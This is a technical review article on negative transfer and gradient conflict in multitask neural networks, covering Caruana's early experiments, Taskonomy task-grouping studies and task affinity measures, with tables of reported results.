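# Negative transfer and gradient conflict in multitask neural networks

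## What it means for tasks to share a network, and how sharing can hurt

Multitask learning means training one machine-learning model on several tasks at once. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and its adjustable numbers are called weights. When a network learns several tasks, they usually share most of its layers. Sharing saves computation and can make the network better at each task than a separate network would be, but it can also make the network worse at some tasks. Researchers call this negative transfer, and many have blamed it on gradient conflict, in which the training signals of two tasks push the same weights in opposing directions.

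The early layers of a network turn raw input into features, numbers that record things such as an edge or a patch of texture, and everything later in the network depends on them. Features are goal-neutral if they are useful for many objectives and no particular objective shaped them. Perhaps one layer of such features can serve many objectives. Or perhaps each objective pushes the early layers towards features that suit it, and a layer that serves several is always a compromise. Multitask experiments bear on this question because they train the same layer on several objectives and measure how much performance on each one improves or worsens.

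### The hope that sharing helps

Rich Caruana named the approach in a 1993 conference paper, *Multitask Learning*, and made the full case for it in a longer 1997 work with the same title. One experiment in the 1997 paper used a simulated road, reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The main task was to choose a steering direction, and eight extra tasks included locating the road's centre and its edges. A network with one shared layer of 16 units learned all nine tasks. Caruana also trained single-task networks with 2, 4, 8 or 16 units and took the best size for each task. The joint network's steering error was 16 per cent lower than that of the best single-task network. Six of the nine tasks showed statistically significant improvements. One task, judging the brightness of the strip beside the road, was 2.7 per cent worse, but this difference was not significant.

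Caruana then shuffled the extra tasks' target answers among the training examples, and the benefit disappeared. So the gain came from information in the extra tasks, not from a side effect of having more outputs. He argued that features learned for one task are available to the others, and that when two tasks depend on the same feature, the network has two noisy signals from which to learn it.

Caruana also noticed that some units specialise, because training can keep a task's connections to a unit close to zero. A shared layer can therefore hold both features that several tasks use and separate sets of features that each serve mainly one task. When he trained one network on 120 small artificial functions, related functions shared hidden units more than unrelated ones did, and functions with nothing in common had a slight tendency to use different units.

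In 1997, Caruana wanted extra tasks to improve a main task, and did not much care whether one finished network could do everything. He advised saving a separate copy of the network for each task, taken when that task performed best, which leaves every task with its own final weights. A robot or car that runs a single network to save time needs one setting of the shared weights that is good for all its tasks at once, which is harder to achieve.

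### One backbone, two heads

A single network can perform two tasks on a photograph of a street. Depth estimation assigns each pixel a distance from the camera, and semantic segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of object it shows. In the design that *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) calls a shared trunk, the photograph first passes through the shared backbone, a stack of layers that both tasks use and update. The backbone's features then go to two small task-specific parts, the heads, one of which produces the depth map and the other the labels.

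These two tasks can benefit from sharing because the depth jumps and the label changes where a car ends and the road behind it begins, so a feature that detects the car's outline helps with both. But depth and label don't always change together. Crawshaw gives the example of two adjacent cars, where the depth jumps between them but the label on both sides is "car".

Training needs a single number to reduce. Each task has a loss, which measures its error, and the joint loss is a weighted sum:

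L = w₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + w₂L₂(θ, φ₂)

Here θ is the backbone's weights, φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights of the two heads, and w₁ and w₂ are the importance of each task. Training on a fixed sum like this is called scalarisation. The gradient g₁ contains the slope of L₁ with respect to every weight in θ, and g₂ does the same for L₂. Each head receives only its own task's gradient, while the backbone receives both. One training step changes θ by −α(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂), where α is a small step size.

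Now suppose the backbone took a step for depth alone, −αg₁. As *Recon* (2023) sets out, the segmentation loss would change by about −α(g₁·g₂), where g₁·g₂ is the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is negative, the segmentation loss rises. The cosine of the angle between the gradients has the same sign:

cos φ = (g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Two gradients conflict when this cosine is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition and adds that conflict is not harmful by itself.

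A backbone with only two weights shows why. Let g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1 and their cosine is about −0.14, so they conflict. With both task weights at 1, the joint step uses the summed gradient (2, 3) and still lowers both losses, L₁ by 9α and L₂ by 4α to first order. If the depth gradient is ten times larger, g₁ = (30, 10), the cosine stays the same because it doesn't depend on the gradients' relative size, but the joint step now raises L₂ by 5α.

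### What counts as harm

Negative transfer occurs when a jointly trained network does worse on unseen data for a task than a single-task baseline, a network trained on that task alone. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) uses the term in this sense. The definition doesn't specify the size of the baseline, and changing that size can change whether a result counts as negative transfer.

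Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on combinations of five vision tasks. In their smaller network, of about 4 million parameters, training on four tasks together gave a total loss 10.69 per cent worse on average than four single-task networks of the same full size. The same joint networks were 4.86 per cent better than four single-task networks that each used a quarter of the computation. When a joint network does worse than full-size baselines, it may only mean that four tasks had to share the capacity that one had before. Doing worse than baselines that split one budget is stronger evidence that sharing hurts, because the same resources would have served the tasks better in separate networks.

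Training depth and segmentation, two of the five tasks, together in the smaller network improved segmentation by 4.17 per cent and made depth 5.41 per cent worse, measured against half-size baselines. In a network of 16.5 million parameters, both improved, segmentation by 1.72 per cent and depth by 3.00 per cent. So calling two tasks incompatible makes little sense without specifying the network.

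### Why gradients oppose each other at the end of training

Even a well-trained joint network may have to give up some accuracy on one task to gain it on another. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other setting of the network's weights is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The results of all such solutions form the Pareto front. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) distinguish the case where a single setting is best for every task, so the front is one point, from the case where the front is a curve of trade-offs, which they consider realistic. Any setting that truly minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, with positive task weights, lies on the front, since a setting that beat it on one task and matched it on the rest would have a smaller sum.

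Suppose that training has reached a minimum of w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, with both weights positive. At a minimum the slope of the sum is zero in every direction of the backbone's weights:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0, and therefore w₁g₁ = −w₂g₂

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Substituting g₁ = −(w₂/w₁)g₂ into the formula for the cosine gives a numerator of −(w₂/w₁)‖g₂‖² and a denominator of (w₂/w₁)‖g₂‖², so the cosine is −1. The only exception is when either gradient is zero, because then the other is too and the cosine is undefined.

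For any number of tasks, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a point Pareto stationary if each head's own gradient is zero and the task gradients on the shared parameters cancel under some set of non-negative weights adding up to 1. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. With three tasks, the gradients can cancel without any pair having a cosine of −1. For example, three equally long gradients at 120 degrees to one another cancel, and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If all the weights are positive, at least one pair must conflict unless all the gradients are zero.

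Total conflict at the end of two-task training therefore follows from arithmetic whenever the tasks' gradients on the backbone still differ. It shows that a small change to the backbone could still improve depth but would worsen segmentation. It doesn't explain this trade-off or show that either task is performing below its baseline. In a two-task experiment in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), joint training reached lower test errors on both tasks than the single-task networks did, although the results still formed a front along which lowering one error raised the other. In an earlier experiment, *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer, and some of the worse transfer occurred where the gradients agreed closely.

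The derivation also concerns gradients over the whole training set. Real training uses small random batches and stops near a minimum, so the cosines that researchers measure vary widely. In *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, Jung, Kang and Han (2026) distinguish conflict on a single photograph from conflict on average. If the tasks' gradients on one photograph are exactly opposed, no small step helps both tasks on that photograph, but one might still help both on average. They also tested a partly trained model on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Training on images with more conflict tended to reduce the loss more. This is only a correlation in one model, but it is evidence against treating every conflict as harmful.

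### Three causes of harm

Too little capacity is the cause that can be described most exactly in mathematics. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyse a linear network with k tasks and a shared layer of q units, in which each head takes a weighted sum of those units. They assume that no task's best prediction is a weighted combination of the others'. If q is at least k, each task can have a unit to itself, so every task can reach its own best training loss at the same time and the Pareto front is a single point. If q is smaller than k, the tasks can't all reach their best losses at once. With one unit and two tasks, for example, both predictions must be multiples of the same number, which can follow one task's target, the other's, or a blend of the two. Hu and colleagues say that the front also shrinks to one point in non-linear networks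 that are wide enough.

That result guarantees that good weights exist but not that training will find them, so a poor optimisation path is the second candidate cause. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and the loss surface curves sharply. The update then mostly follows the larger gradient, and that task improves less than expected from its slope, while the other worsens more than expected. Their remedy is gradient surgery, which alters the tasks' gradients before the update so that they conflict less. Standley and colleagues list simpler possible causes, including tasks that need to learn at different rates.

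An experiment by Caruana shows that one task can change which solution another reaches, even when the network has ample capacity. He built a task with two solutions, neither of which training favored, and trained it alongside a second task. The second task could use only one of these solutions, and training always led it away from that one. The first task then usually reached the other solution. The second task had changed the path of training and therefore the features the network learned.

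The remaining candidate is worse generalisation from finite data, where the joint network fits its training examples well enough but does badly on new ones. Sharing biases a network towards features that explain several tasks, and this bias can be wrong for one of them. Caruana also warned that when one task begins to fit noise, the overlap in the shared layer can cause other tasks to do the same. Training loss can also show a conflict between tasks that is absent on new data. Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into French, with about 41 million examples, and into Romanian, with about 610,000. The training losses showed a clear trade-off between the two languages, but there was none on test sentences, where one mixture of the data was best for both.

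Each cause calls for a different check. If limited capacity causes the harm, a wider backbone should reduce it. If the training path causes it, a better choice of step size or task weights should reduce it at the same width. Poor generalisation is the cause when the joint network does worse on test data than single-task networks with the same training loss. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* makes this comparison by plotting generalisation against training loss. The causes can occur together, and a wider network also changes the training path and generalisation.

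### Three answers, and what each predicts

A shared layer might serve several tasks well by learning common features, so that depth and segmentation both use the same outlines and surfaces. If it is wide enough, it might instead hold separate features for each task, with little information passing between them. A layer may also be too small to serve all the tasks, in which case at least one falls short of its baseline whatever the weights are. Some width always provides enough capacity, because a backbone as wide as all the single-task backbones combined could contain them, with zero weights on the connections between them.

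Only features common to several tasks would be evidence for goal-neutral features, and even that evidence would be inconclusive. Features that suit both depth and segmentation may still be shaped by those two tasks and be useless for a third. Experimenters may not even be able to tell from losses alone which kind of feature a layer holds, so they have to intervene. In the linear network of Hu and colleagues, for example, one can multiply the shared units by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse in the heads, and leave every prediction unchanged.

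Widening the network can help show whether tasks share features. If they do, joint training should match or beat the single-task baselines at modest widths, and extra tasks should need little extra width. If each task needs its own features, a narrow layer should cause harm that fades as the layer widens, and the width needed should rise roughly in line with the number of tasks. Caruana's results were closer to the second pattern. The best size for the shared layer usually increased with the number of tasks, and performance often dropped when that layer was much smaller than the single-task layers combined. If no layer of the original size serves all the tasks, a larger one is the obvious remedy. Harm that persists in a backbone large enough to contain all the single-task ones cannot come from a lack of capacity, which leaves the optimisation path or generalisation as the likely causes.

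Researchers can also split layers, giving each task its own copy of part of the backbone. If the tasks use common features, a split at constant total size should hurt performance, because each copy has fewer units and loses the other tasks' training signal. If the features are already partitioned by task, the same split should change little. If the layer was too small, a split should help when it adds weights and do little when it does not. A comparison in which the total size grows therefore cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of added capacity.

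Finally, they can freeze the backbone by fixing its weights and training only new heads. This stops gradient conflict in the backbone because no task updates it. If the features are useful across many tasks, a small head should do nearly as well on a new task as a network trained for that task. A partitioned backbone should work for tasks whose features it already contains and do poorly on a task that needs others. If no layer of that size can work for all the tasks, some heads will perform poorly on any frozen backbone of that size. Unfreezing the backbone for one of those tasks should improve performance on that task and worsen it on the rest.

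## Five vision tasks trained in every combination

Five tasks form 31 possible groups, from each task alone to all five together. In 2020, Standley and colleagues trained a separate network for every group in each of four settings, which differed in network size, amount of data or choice of tasks. The experiment can show whether the tasks themselves cause the harm from sharing a network. If two tasks need incompatible features, they should perform badly together in every network, whatever its size.

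### The data and the networks

The images came from Taskonomy, a dataset that Amir Zamir and colleagues published in 2018 to study how well features learned for one visual task transfer to another. It has about 4 million images from 3D scans of about 600 buildings, with labels for 26 tasks. *AutoTaskFormer* (2023), which trained vision transformers on 16 of the tasks, gives slightly different counts of 4.5 million images and 500 buildings. Because the same images have labels for many tasks, researchers can change the combination of tasks without changing the images. Standley and colleagues trained on about 3.9 million images and tested on about 50,000 from other buildings.

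The first set of tasks was semantic segmentation, depth estimation, surface normal prediction, keypoint detection and edge detection. Surface normal prediction gives the direction each visible surface faces, keypoint detection marks distinctive points in the image, and edge detection marks sharp changes in brightness. Depth and normals both concern 3D shape, while keypoints and edges both concern the flat image, so researchers could use the set to test whether similar tasks train well together.

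The first setting used the smaller of two convolutional networks, and the second used the larger one, which has about four times as many parameters. The third kept the larger network but cut the training data to 199,498 images, about 5 per cent of the total. The fourth went back to the full data with a second set of tasks. In all four, the training loss was the plain average of the task losses, and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) started at the same value for every network, with no search for better settings.

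### More tasks and smaller baselines

Against both kinds of baseline, the small network's results changed with the number of tasks.

| Tasks trained together | Against full-size single-task networks | Against single-task networks of equal total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

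The middle column compares the joint network with a baseline of fixed size, and the joint network does much worse with five tasks than with two. In the right-hand column, the baseline networks shrink as tasks are added, so a five-task network is compared with five networks that each have a fifth of its computation. The improvement from two tasks to four in that column is therefore partly due to weaker baselines. From four tasks to five, the joint network lost almost all of its advantage even though the baselines became weaker still.

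### Edges and segmentation

These averages hide large differences between pairs. In the small network, edge detection did 34.64 per cent worse when trained with semantic segmentation than when trained alone, while segmentation did 3.07 per cent better. Both figures are relative to single-task networks with half the joint network's computation.

Gradient conflict alone cannot explain why segmentation gained and edge detection lost. When gradients conflict, a small step for either task raises the other's loss. If segmentation had a much larger gradient, edge detection could lose far more, but segmentation still would not gain. Segmentation improved with all four partners, by between 3.07 and 8.50 per cent, and improved least with edge detection. Part of these gains may come from the baseline, which gave segmentation a half-size backbone instead of the full-size one it used with a partner.

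Equal loss weights may have put edge detection at a disadvantage. A task with a small loss tends to have small gradients, so the other task mostly determines the backbone's updates. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) reported that edge detection had the smallest loss of all the tasks in its transformer experiments. Methods that balance losses or gradients mainly improved edge detection, often while worsening performance on other tasks.

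But the weights were also equal in the larger network, where edge detection did 27.80 per cent better when trained with segmentation, and segmentation did 0.03 per cent better. When the larger network had only 5 per cent of the data, training the two tasks together made edge detection 21.93 per cent worse and segmentation 5.62 per cent worse.

The next table shows all the pairs from the first set of tasks. Each cell gives the percentage change in performance on the column's task when it is trained with the row's task. The three figures in each cell are for the small network, the larger network, and the larger network with little data. Positive numbers are improvements.

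| Partner | Segmentation | Depth | Normals | Keypoints | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | – | −5.41 / 3.00 / 1.91 | −11.29 / −2.79 / −6.00 | −4.32 / −5.20 / −9.91 | −34.64 / 27.80 / −21.93 |
| Depth | 4.17 / 1.72 / −12.63 | – | −3.55 / 1.18 / 2.95 | 3.49 / −3.52 / 1.44 | 3.76 / 25.73 / −9.70 |
| Normals | 8.50 / 10.81 / 8.32 | 2.48 / 7.12 / 15.38 | – | 1.37 / 88.98 / −1.35 | 12.33 / 71.59 / 52.08 |
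| Keypoints | 4.82 / 3.12 / −5.84 | 1.38 / −0.41 / −7.21 | −0.02 / −10.12 / −2.26 | – | −5.26 / 61.07 / 55.63 |
| Edges | 3.07 / 0.03 / −5.62 | −0.92 / −1.40 / 6.02 | −4.42 / −4.78 / −4.16 | 1.37 / −3.05 / −5.02 | – |

Seven of the 20 figures change sign from the small network to the larger one. Four losses become gains, and three gains become losses. The two sets of figures have a correlation of 0.08, so results from one network were almost no guide to results from the other.

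Standley and colleagues concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in the larger network. The average change rises from −1.15 to 13.54 per cent, but the number of gains rises only from 11 to 12. Nearly all the rise in the average comes from five cells: the four for edge detection and the one for keypoints trained with normals. The other 15 average −0.04 per cent in the small network and −0.29 per cent in the larger one. Gains of 60 to 90 per cent are also suspiciously large. The half-size networks for edges and keypoints may have trained badly without a search for good settings, which would make any joint network look good by comparison.

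Joint training did not help most when data were scarce, though researchers often expect it to because each task adds some training signal. With 5 per cent of the data, only 8 of the 20 figures are gains, and the four tasks other than edge detection did 1.5 per cent worse on average.

### Helpful partners and similar tasks

Surface normals were the most reliable partner. Across all four settings, training with normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases. Standley and colleagues suggest this may be because normals are uniform across a surface and preserve 3D edges. Although normals helped other tasks, they usually did worse with a partner themselves. With the first set of tasks, their performance fell in 10 of 12 cases, including every case where the partner was segmentation, keypoints or edges.

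Similarity between tasks was a poor guide to which ones would train well together. In the small network, depth and normals did 0.54 per cent worse together, averaged across the two tasks, and keypoints and edges did 1.95 per cent worse. The best pair in that network was normals and edges, a 3D task and a 2D task, with an average gain of 3.95 per cent. In the larger network, however, depth and normals helped each other.

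Joint training worked better on the second set of tasks. Four of them involved 3D shape: predicting surface normals (also in the first set), finding the edges where one object hides another, re-rendering the scene under new lighting, and estimating how surfaces curve. Of the 12 figures for pairs of these four tasks, 11 were gains, none above 5 per cent. The fifth task, reproducing the input image, made the others 1.79 per cent worse on average.

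### Transfer affinity and joint-training affinity

Task affinity can also mean how well one task's features transfer to another. To measure this, Zamir and colleagues trained a network on one task, then trained a small readout to predict a second task from the network's high-level features. Crawshaw calls this the first large-scale study of transfer between tasks. These transfer affinities might seem useful for deciding which tasks to train together.

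Standley and colleagues found no sign that tasks that transfer well to each other also train well together. They averaged each pair's two transfer scores and its two joint-training scores, then correlated the averages. The correlation was −0.12 with the small network, −0.14 with the larger one, −0.24 with little data and −0.15 with the second set of tasks. Depth and normals had the highest transfer affinity of any pair in the first set, yet training them together in the small network made their performance worse on average.

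Each correlation is based on only ten pairs, though. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.12 runs from about −0.70 to 0.55, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Averaging the two directions also hides differences like the one between edges and segmentation. The results rule out using transfer affinity as a close substitute for joint-training affinity, but don't show that the two are unrelated.

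There are good reasons for results to differ between transfer and joint training. In transfer, the first task has finished shaping the features before the second uses them, whereas in joint training both tasks shape the features at every layer and compete for capacity. A network trained on depth may have learned most of what it needs to predict surface normals, even if training on both tasks together makes each slightly worse. Transfer also depends on the network. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models that process both images and text on one visual task at a time and measured the effect on others. In the Qwen-2.5-VL family, the average benefit to other tasks grew with model size, while the average harm showed no consistent trend.

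### Choosing groups under a compute budget

Since neither similarity nor transfer predicted which tasks would work together, Standley and colleagues searched the trained networks directly. Their candidates were the 31 networks plus five half-size single-task networks, making 36. A solution S is any set of these that covers all five tasks. If several networks in the set perform the same task, the solution uses the best one. The search minimises

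L(S) = Σₜ minₙ∈S L(n, t), subject to Σₙ∈S cₙ ≤ b

where L(n, t) is network n's loss on task t, cₙ is the computation it needs per image, and b is the budget. The problem is hard in general, but for fewer than ten tasks a branch-and-bound search, which discards sets that cannot beat the best found so far, takes less time than training the networks.

With a budget of 2.5 full-size networks, the search chose two full-size networks and one half-size network. One full-size network learned segmentation, depth and normals, and the other learned keypoints, edges and normals. The half-size network learned only normals and supplied the final predictions for that task. The full-size networks learned normals solely to improve their other tasks.

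In the small-network setting, a budget of five full-size networks allows one for each task, but the best solution used three-task networks for segmentation, depth and edges, and single-task networks only for normals and keypoints. The best solution at a budget of 2.5 also beat five full-size single-task networks, which use twice that budget. In all four settings, the chosen groups had a lower total loss than either separate training or one joint network.

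Some of this advantage may come from luck in training. Each task appears in 16 of the 31 groups, so the search can choose the best of 16 networks for it, while the single-task baseline has only one network per task. If results vary from run to run, the best of 16 will tend to beat the baseline even when training with other tasks makes no difference. Standley and colleagues left out error bars because their test set was large, but a large test set does not reduce variation between training runs.

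Training every group becomes impractical as tasks are added, since ten tasks form 1,023 groups. One of the study's two shortcuts is to train each candidate network on a fifth of the data, use these early results to search for good groups, and then finish training only the chosen networks. This reduces the training computation to about a twentieth. However, early and final losses had a correlation of only 0.49 in the small-network setting, and the resulting groups were often worse than the best ones.

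The other shortcut fully trains only single tasks and pairs, and uses their losses to predict those of larger groups. If segmentation has a loss of 0.50 when trained with depth and 0.46 when trained with normals, its predicted loss when trained with both is the average, 0.48. The groups this method chose were always close to the best and often as good. It saved only about 45 per cent of the training time with five tasks, but the saving grows with more tasks because the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of pairs.

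### Later tests

*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) partly repeated the experiment a year later, though its main aim was to estimate task affinity with less compute, from a single training run. It used the same five tasks, a smaller release of Taskonomy and one run per network. One network trained jointly on all five tasks had a total test loss of 0.5940, about 11 per cent higher than the 0.5347 for five single-task networks of the same size. (The five task losses listed for the joint network add up to 0.6048, which would make the gap 13 per cent.) The best division of the tasks between two networks reduced the total to 0.5176, and it used the same two groups of three tasks that the 2020 search had chosen for its full-size networks.

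Training normals and keypoints together again lowered the keypoint loss, from 0.0910 to 0.0568, and raised the normals loss, from 0.0975 to 0.1110. With all five tasks in one network, the normals loss was 0.1076, and with three times as many channels in every layer it was 0.1090. GradNorm, which adjusts the task weights during training, lowered it to 0.1011 at the original size. So equal weights probably caused part of the harm to normals, and a shortage of capacity looks less likely. This test isn't decisive, though, because tripling the channels still doesn't make room for five complete single-task networks.

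Fifty and colleagues also showed that the missing search for training settings could matter, because changing one setting changed which tasks were best trained together. They trained networks on all 511 possible combinations of nine tasks that recognise attributes of faces, first with standard settings and then with twice the learning rate. At the standard rate, the groups that had been best at the doubled rate were between 1.22 and 3.21 per cent less accurate than the best groups.

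Jeong and Yoon ran the closest equivalent experiment with transformers, using 11 Taskonomy tasks with equal weights. They tested four sizes of vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. Compared with single-task networks of the same size, plain joint training was 9.21 per cent worse in the smallest network, then 11.39, 6.35 and 8.65 per cent worse as size increased, so a bigger network did not reliably reduce the harm. Normals did between 8 and 26 per cent worse in three of the sizes but 12 per cent better in the second largest, so joint training did not always harm even this task. Edge detection changed by only about 2 per cent or less at every size, which adds to the suspicion that the huge swings reported in 2020 were largely due to how those networks were trained. These experiments compare single tasks only with the full set of 11,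 so they cannot confirm or refute the results for particular pairs.

Jeong and Yoon also changed the order of the updates in their largest transformer. When they updated the network for each task in turn, instead of all at once, the average drop in performance relative to the baselines fell from 8.65 to 2.48 per cent. Grouping tasks that helped each other, and updating the network for one group at a time, reduced it to 1.42 per cent. The network's size and the data stayed the same, so a lack of capacity did not cause most of the original drop. Updating in turn takes more training steps for each batch of images, which may explain some of the improvement.

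### What a change of sign shows about features

Segmentation and edge detection did poorly together in the small network, but in the larger network of 2020, edge detection beat its half-size baseline and segmentation matched its own. The poor result was therefore not a fixed property of the two tasks, and they do not need features that exclude each other. The larger network had both more layers and wider ones, so it is harder to say what caused the difference.

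The good result still doesn't show that the two tasks shared features. The larger backbone could have held separate features for each task. If segmentation needed less than half of the capacity, edge detection could use the rest and beat its half-size baseline while segmentation matched its own, which is the pattern in the table. Shared features or a badly trained edge detection baseline could also produce these figures.

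*Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) describes one way to tell these apart, by measuring how important each filter in a jointly trained network is to each task. One experiment trained a network on depth estimation and a copy of that task with noise added to its answers. The two tasks relied on largely the same filters when there was little noise, and on increasingly different filters as the noise increased, so the balance between shared and separate features depended on the tasks.

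Features that suit several tasks may also work poorly for another. *VersaViT* (2026) further trained the vision backbone of a model that handles both images and text. Training on question answering and image captioning improved the answers but degraded the detailed features that tasks such as depth estimation need. Training on depth estimation together with question answering improved both.

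## Measuring one task's effect on another during training

Training a separate network for every group of tasks shows which groups work, but it takes a lot of compute and shows only the final result. In 2021, Fifty and colleagues proposed Task Affinity Grouping, which needs only one joint training run to choose the groups. During that run, it measures how a gradient step for one task changes the losses of the others.

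### A trial step for each task

At a given point in training, the program saves the backbone's weights and records each task's loss on the current batch of images. It then updates the backbone with task i's gradient alone, leaves the heads unchanged, and recomputes task j's loss on the same batch. The affinity of i onto j at that step is

Z(i→j) = 1 − (j's loss after i's step) / (j's loss before it)

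If a step for segmentation lowers the depth loss from 0.50 to 0.49, the affinity of segmentation onto depth is 1 − 0.49/0.50 = 0.02. If the depth loss rises to 0.51 instead, the affinity is −0.02. Dividing by the old loss makes tasks with large and small losses comparable. The program then restores the saved weights, repeats the trial for the other tasks, and takes the ordinary joint step. The final scores are the affinities averaged over the whole run.

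For a small step of size α, task j's loss falls by about α(gᵢ·gⱼ), so the score is roughly α(gᵢ·gⱼ)/Lⱼ. The score usually has the same sign as the cosine between the two gradients, but it also depends on their size. The inner product is the same in both directions, so under this approximation two tasks must either help or hurt each other at any one step. Larger steps and averaging over the run can break this symmetry, but the measure is still poorly suited to detecting one-way help, such as the help edge detection gave segmentation in the small network of 2020.

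### From scores to groups

For a group of three or more tasks, the method averages the pairwise scores, just as Standley and colleagues averaged pairwise losses. A search like theirs then finds the set of networks with the highest total affinity, counting each task only in the network that will make its final predictions. Finally, the method trains the chosen networks from scratch.

The method never gives a task its own network. A task's own step lowers its loss on the same batch far more reliably than another task's step does, so a task's score for its own step is not comparable to its score for another task's step. Fifty et al. found that a single-task network was never the best choice in their experiments.

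A high affinity at one step doesn't guarantee that two tasks will train well together. Fifty and colleagues give a counterexample in which a step for task b lowers task a's loss more than a step for task c does, yet a joint step for a and c lowers it more than a joint step for a and b. They offer a proof that this can't happen if a's loss surface is bowl-shaped, the three gradients have equal length, and the cosine between the gradients of a and c is below a limit. Unless the surface curves almost equally in all directions, that limit is close to −1, so c's gradient would have to oppose a's almost exactly, although they call these conditions mild.

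### Results on faces and indoor scenes

The first test used the nine face-attribute tasks and about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. Fifty and colleagues added up the nine error rates, in percentage points. One network for all nine tasks had a total error of 50.00. The next table gives the totals for groups chosen in four ways: by affinity, by the cosine between gradients, by the 2020 shortcut from Standley and colleagues of training every pair, and by training all 511 possible groups.

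| Number of networks | Affinity | Gradient cosine | All pairs | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.66 | 49.86 | 49.73 | 49.37 |
| 3 | 49.52 | 50.63 | 49.73 | 48.92 |
| 4 | 49.49 | 49.51 | 49.73 | 48.57 |

Grouping tasks by affinity did slightly better than training all pairs, and finding the groups was 22 times faster. It achieved about half of the possible improvement with two networks and about a third with four. The last column somewhat overstates the achievable improvement, because Fifty and colleagues chose those groups by their test error. All the improvements are small, but extra capacity doesn't explain them, because a joint network with two, three or four times as many channels had a total error above 50.5. Joint training also wasn't harmful overall. The nine errors listed for single-task networks add up to 50.96, although the paper's table gives their total as 49.99.

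On Taskonomy, Fifty and colleagues report that grouping tasks by affinity gave a test loss 10.0 per cent lower than training all five together. The losses they list give slightly larger reductions, of 11.0 per cent with two networks and 11.7 per cent with three. Most of the improvement only reversed the harm from joint training. Compared with five single-task networks, the losses were 1.1 and 1.9 per cent lower, and each figure comes from a single run.

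With two networks, grouping tasks by affinity put segmentation, depth and normals in one group and edges and keypoints in the other, much as a person might. Grouping by gradient cosine gave the same result. But the networks that predict keypoints best also train on normals, which the affinity scores did not reflect. With three networks, the groups chosen by training all pairs combined keypoints with normals, which is the main reason their total loss was 0.4923, against 0.5246 for the groups chosen by affinity.

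Fifty and colleagues also used affinity to pick one partner for each of nine CelebA attributes. This method picked the best partner for two of them. For the attribute labelled a8, it picked the worst, which made accuracy 1.59 per cent lower than expected with a random partner, while the best partner would have made it 1.61 per cent higher. *DMTG* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the nine attributes by name, and if the order is the same, a8 is rosy cheeks. No other task had much effect on a8's loss during training. After rescaling, the highest and lowest affinities onto a8 differed by 0.04, and the smallest difference for any other attribute was 0.16.

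Across the nine attributes, the gain from the chosen partner had a correlation of 0.93 with the gain from the best partner. This correlation depends heavily on a9, which had by far the largest gain. Without a9, it falls to about 0.63.

### Affinity over the course of training

In the first steps of training, all the tasks helped one another by similar amounts, but their affinities soon diverged. Fifty and colleagues suggest that the network may first learn general features of faces that are useful for every task, and then specialise.

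They did not examine the features, so this remains a conjecture. A network with random weights is bad at every task, so almost any change that makes its features more informative could help all of them, even if the features are still not good enough for any task. Freezing the backbone after those first steps and training new heads on it could test whether they are. Even if the heads did well, the features might still be of little use for other images, because all nine tasks concern faces.

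Affinities kept changing after the early steps. At first, a6 helped a5 more than a7 did, but later it helped less. (These tasks are probably moustache, goatee and no beard.) Scores from only part of the run gave worse groups. Over budgets of two, three and four networks, groups chosen from the whole run were 5.13 per cent more accurate than random groups. The advantage fell to 3.67 per cent with scores from the first quarter of training, 4.31 per cent with a quarter from the middle, and 4.02 per cent with the last quarter. Measuring at every tenth step instead of every step made no difference.

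Some relationships were more stable. The affinity between a1 and a7 stayed high throughout training and was similar when the researchers replaced all the other tasks in the network. They checked only a few such cases and warn that a very disruptive task could change the result.

If affinities change during training, the groups could change too. Jeong and Yoon's method, which lowered the average harm in their largest transformer, changes the number of groups and their members throughout training. Each task starts in its own group. The method then tracks the affinities, puts tasks that help each other in the same group, and separates two tasks when their joint update stops lowering the loss of one of them.

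### Changing the training settings

The best groups also depend on settings unrelated to the content of the tasks, as shown by the losses of up to 3.21 per cent after a change of learning rate. Fifty and colleagues found a smaller effect for batch size. Groups that were best with half the batch size were 0.25 to 1.87 per cent less accurate under the standard settings than the best groups for those settings.

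As in the 2020 search, lucky runs could explain part of these gaps, because a group's good luck in one setting won't carry over to another. Repeating the standard setting with new random seeds would show how much accuracy is lost this way, but Fifty and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Do tasks need the same training inputs?

Every CelebA photograph has labels for all nine attributes, but in other fields each task may have its own data. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue that gradients reveal how two tasks are related only if the tasks share enough training inputs. They used networks that predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. For each pair of tasks, they compared the cosine between the tasks' gradients with the correlation between their labels on molecules that had both.

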